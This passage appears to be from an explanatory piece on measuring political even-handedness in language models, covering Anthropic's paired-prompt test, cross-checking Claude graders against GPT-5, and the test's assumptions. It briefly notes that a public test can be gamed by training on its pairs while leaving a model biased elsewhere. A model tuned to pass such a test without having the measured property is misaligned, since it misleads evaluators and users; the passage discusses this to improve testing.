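To compare the responses, Anthropic used Claude models as graders and checked them by having OpenAI's GPT-5 grade responses to a sample of 250 prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one of the responses sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked. A model's score can therefore depend on the grader, just as LLMORPH's violation rates depended on how it compared texts.

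The relation also assumes that both requests deserve an equally strong answer. That is reasonable for many disputes about values, but less so when one side relies on a factual claim that the evidence contradicts. An honest essay for that side might have to be shorter or more heavily qualified, and the test would count this as a violation. Someone still has to choose the topics by judging which questions are open.

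Anthropic also trains Claude to be even-handed. This undermines the test less than training on consistency undermines a test of accuracy, because a model that really treats both sides alike has the property the test is meant to measure. But Anthropic has made the test public, so a developer could train a model on the test's pairs and leave it biased on other topics. An outside tester can check for this by writing new pairs and keeping them private.
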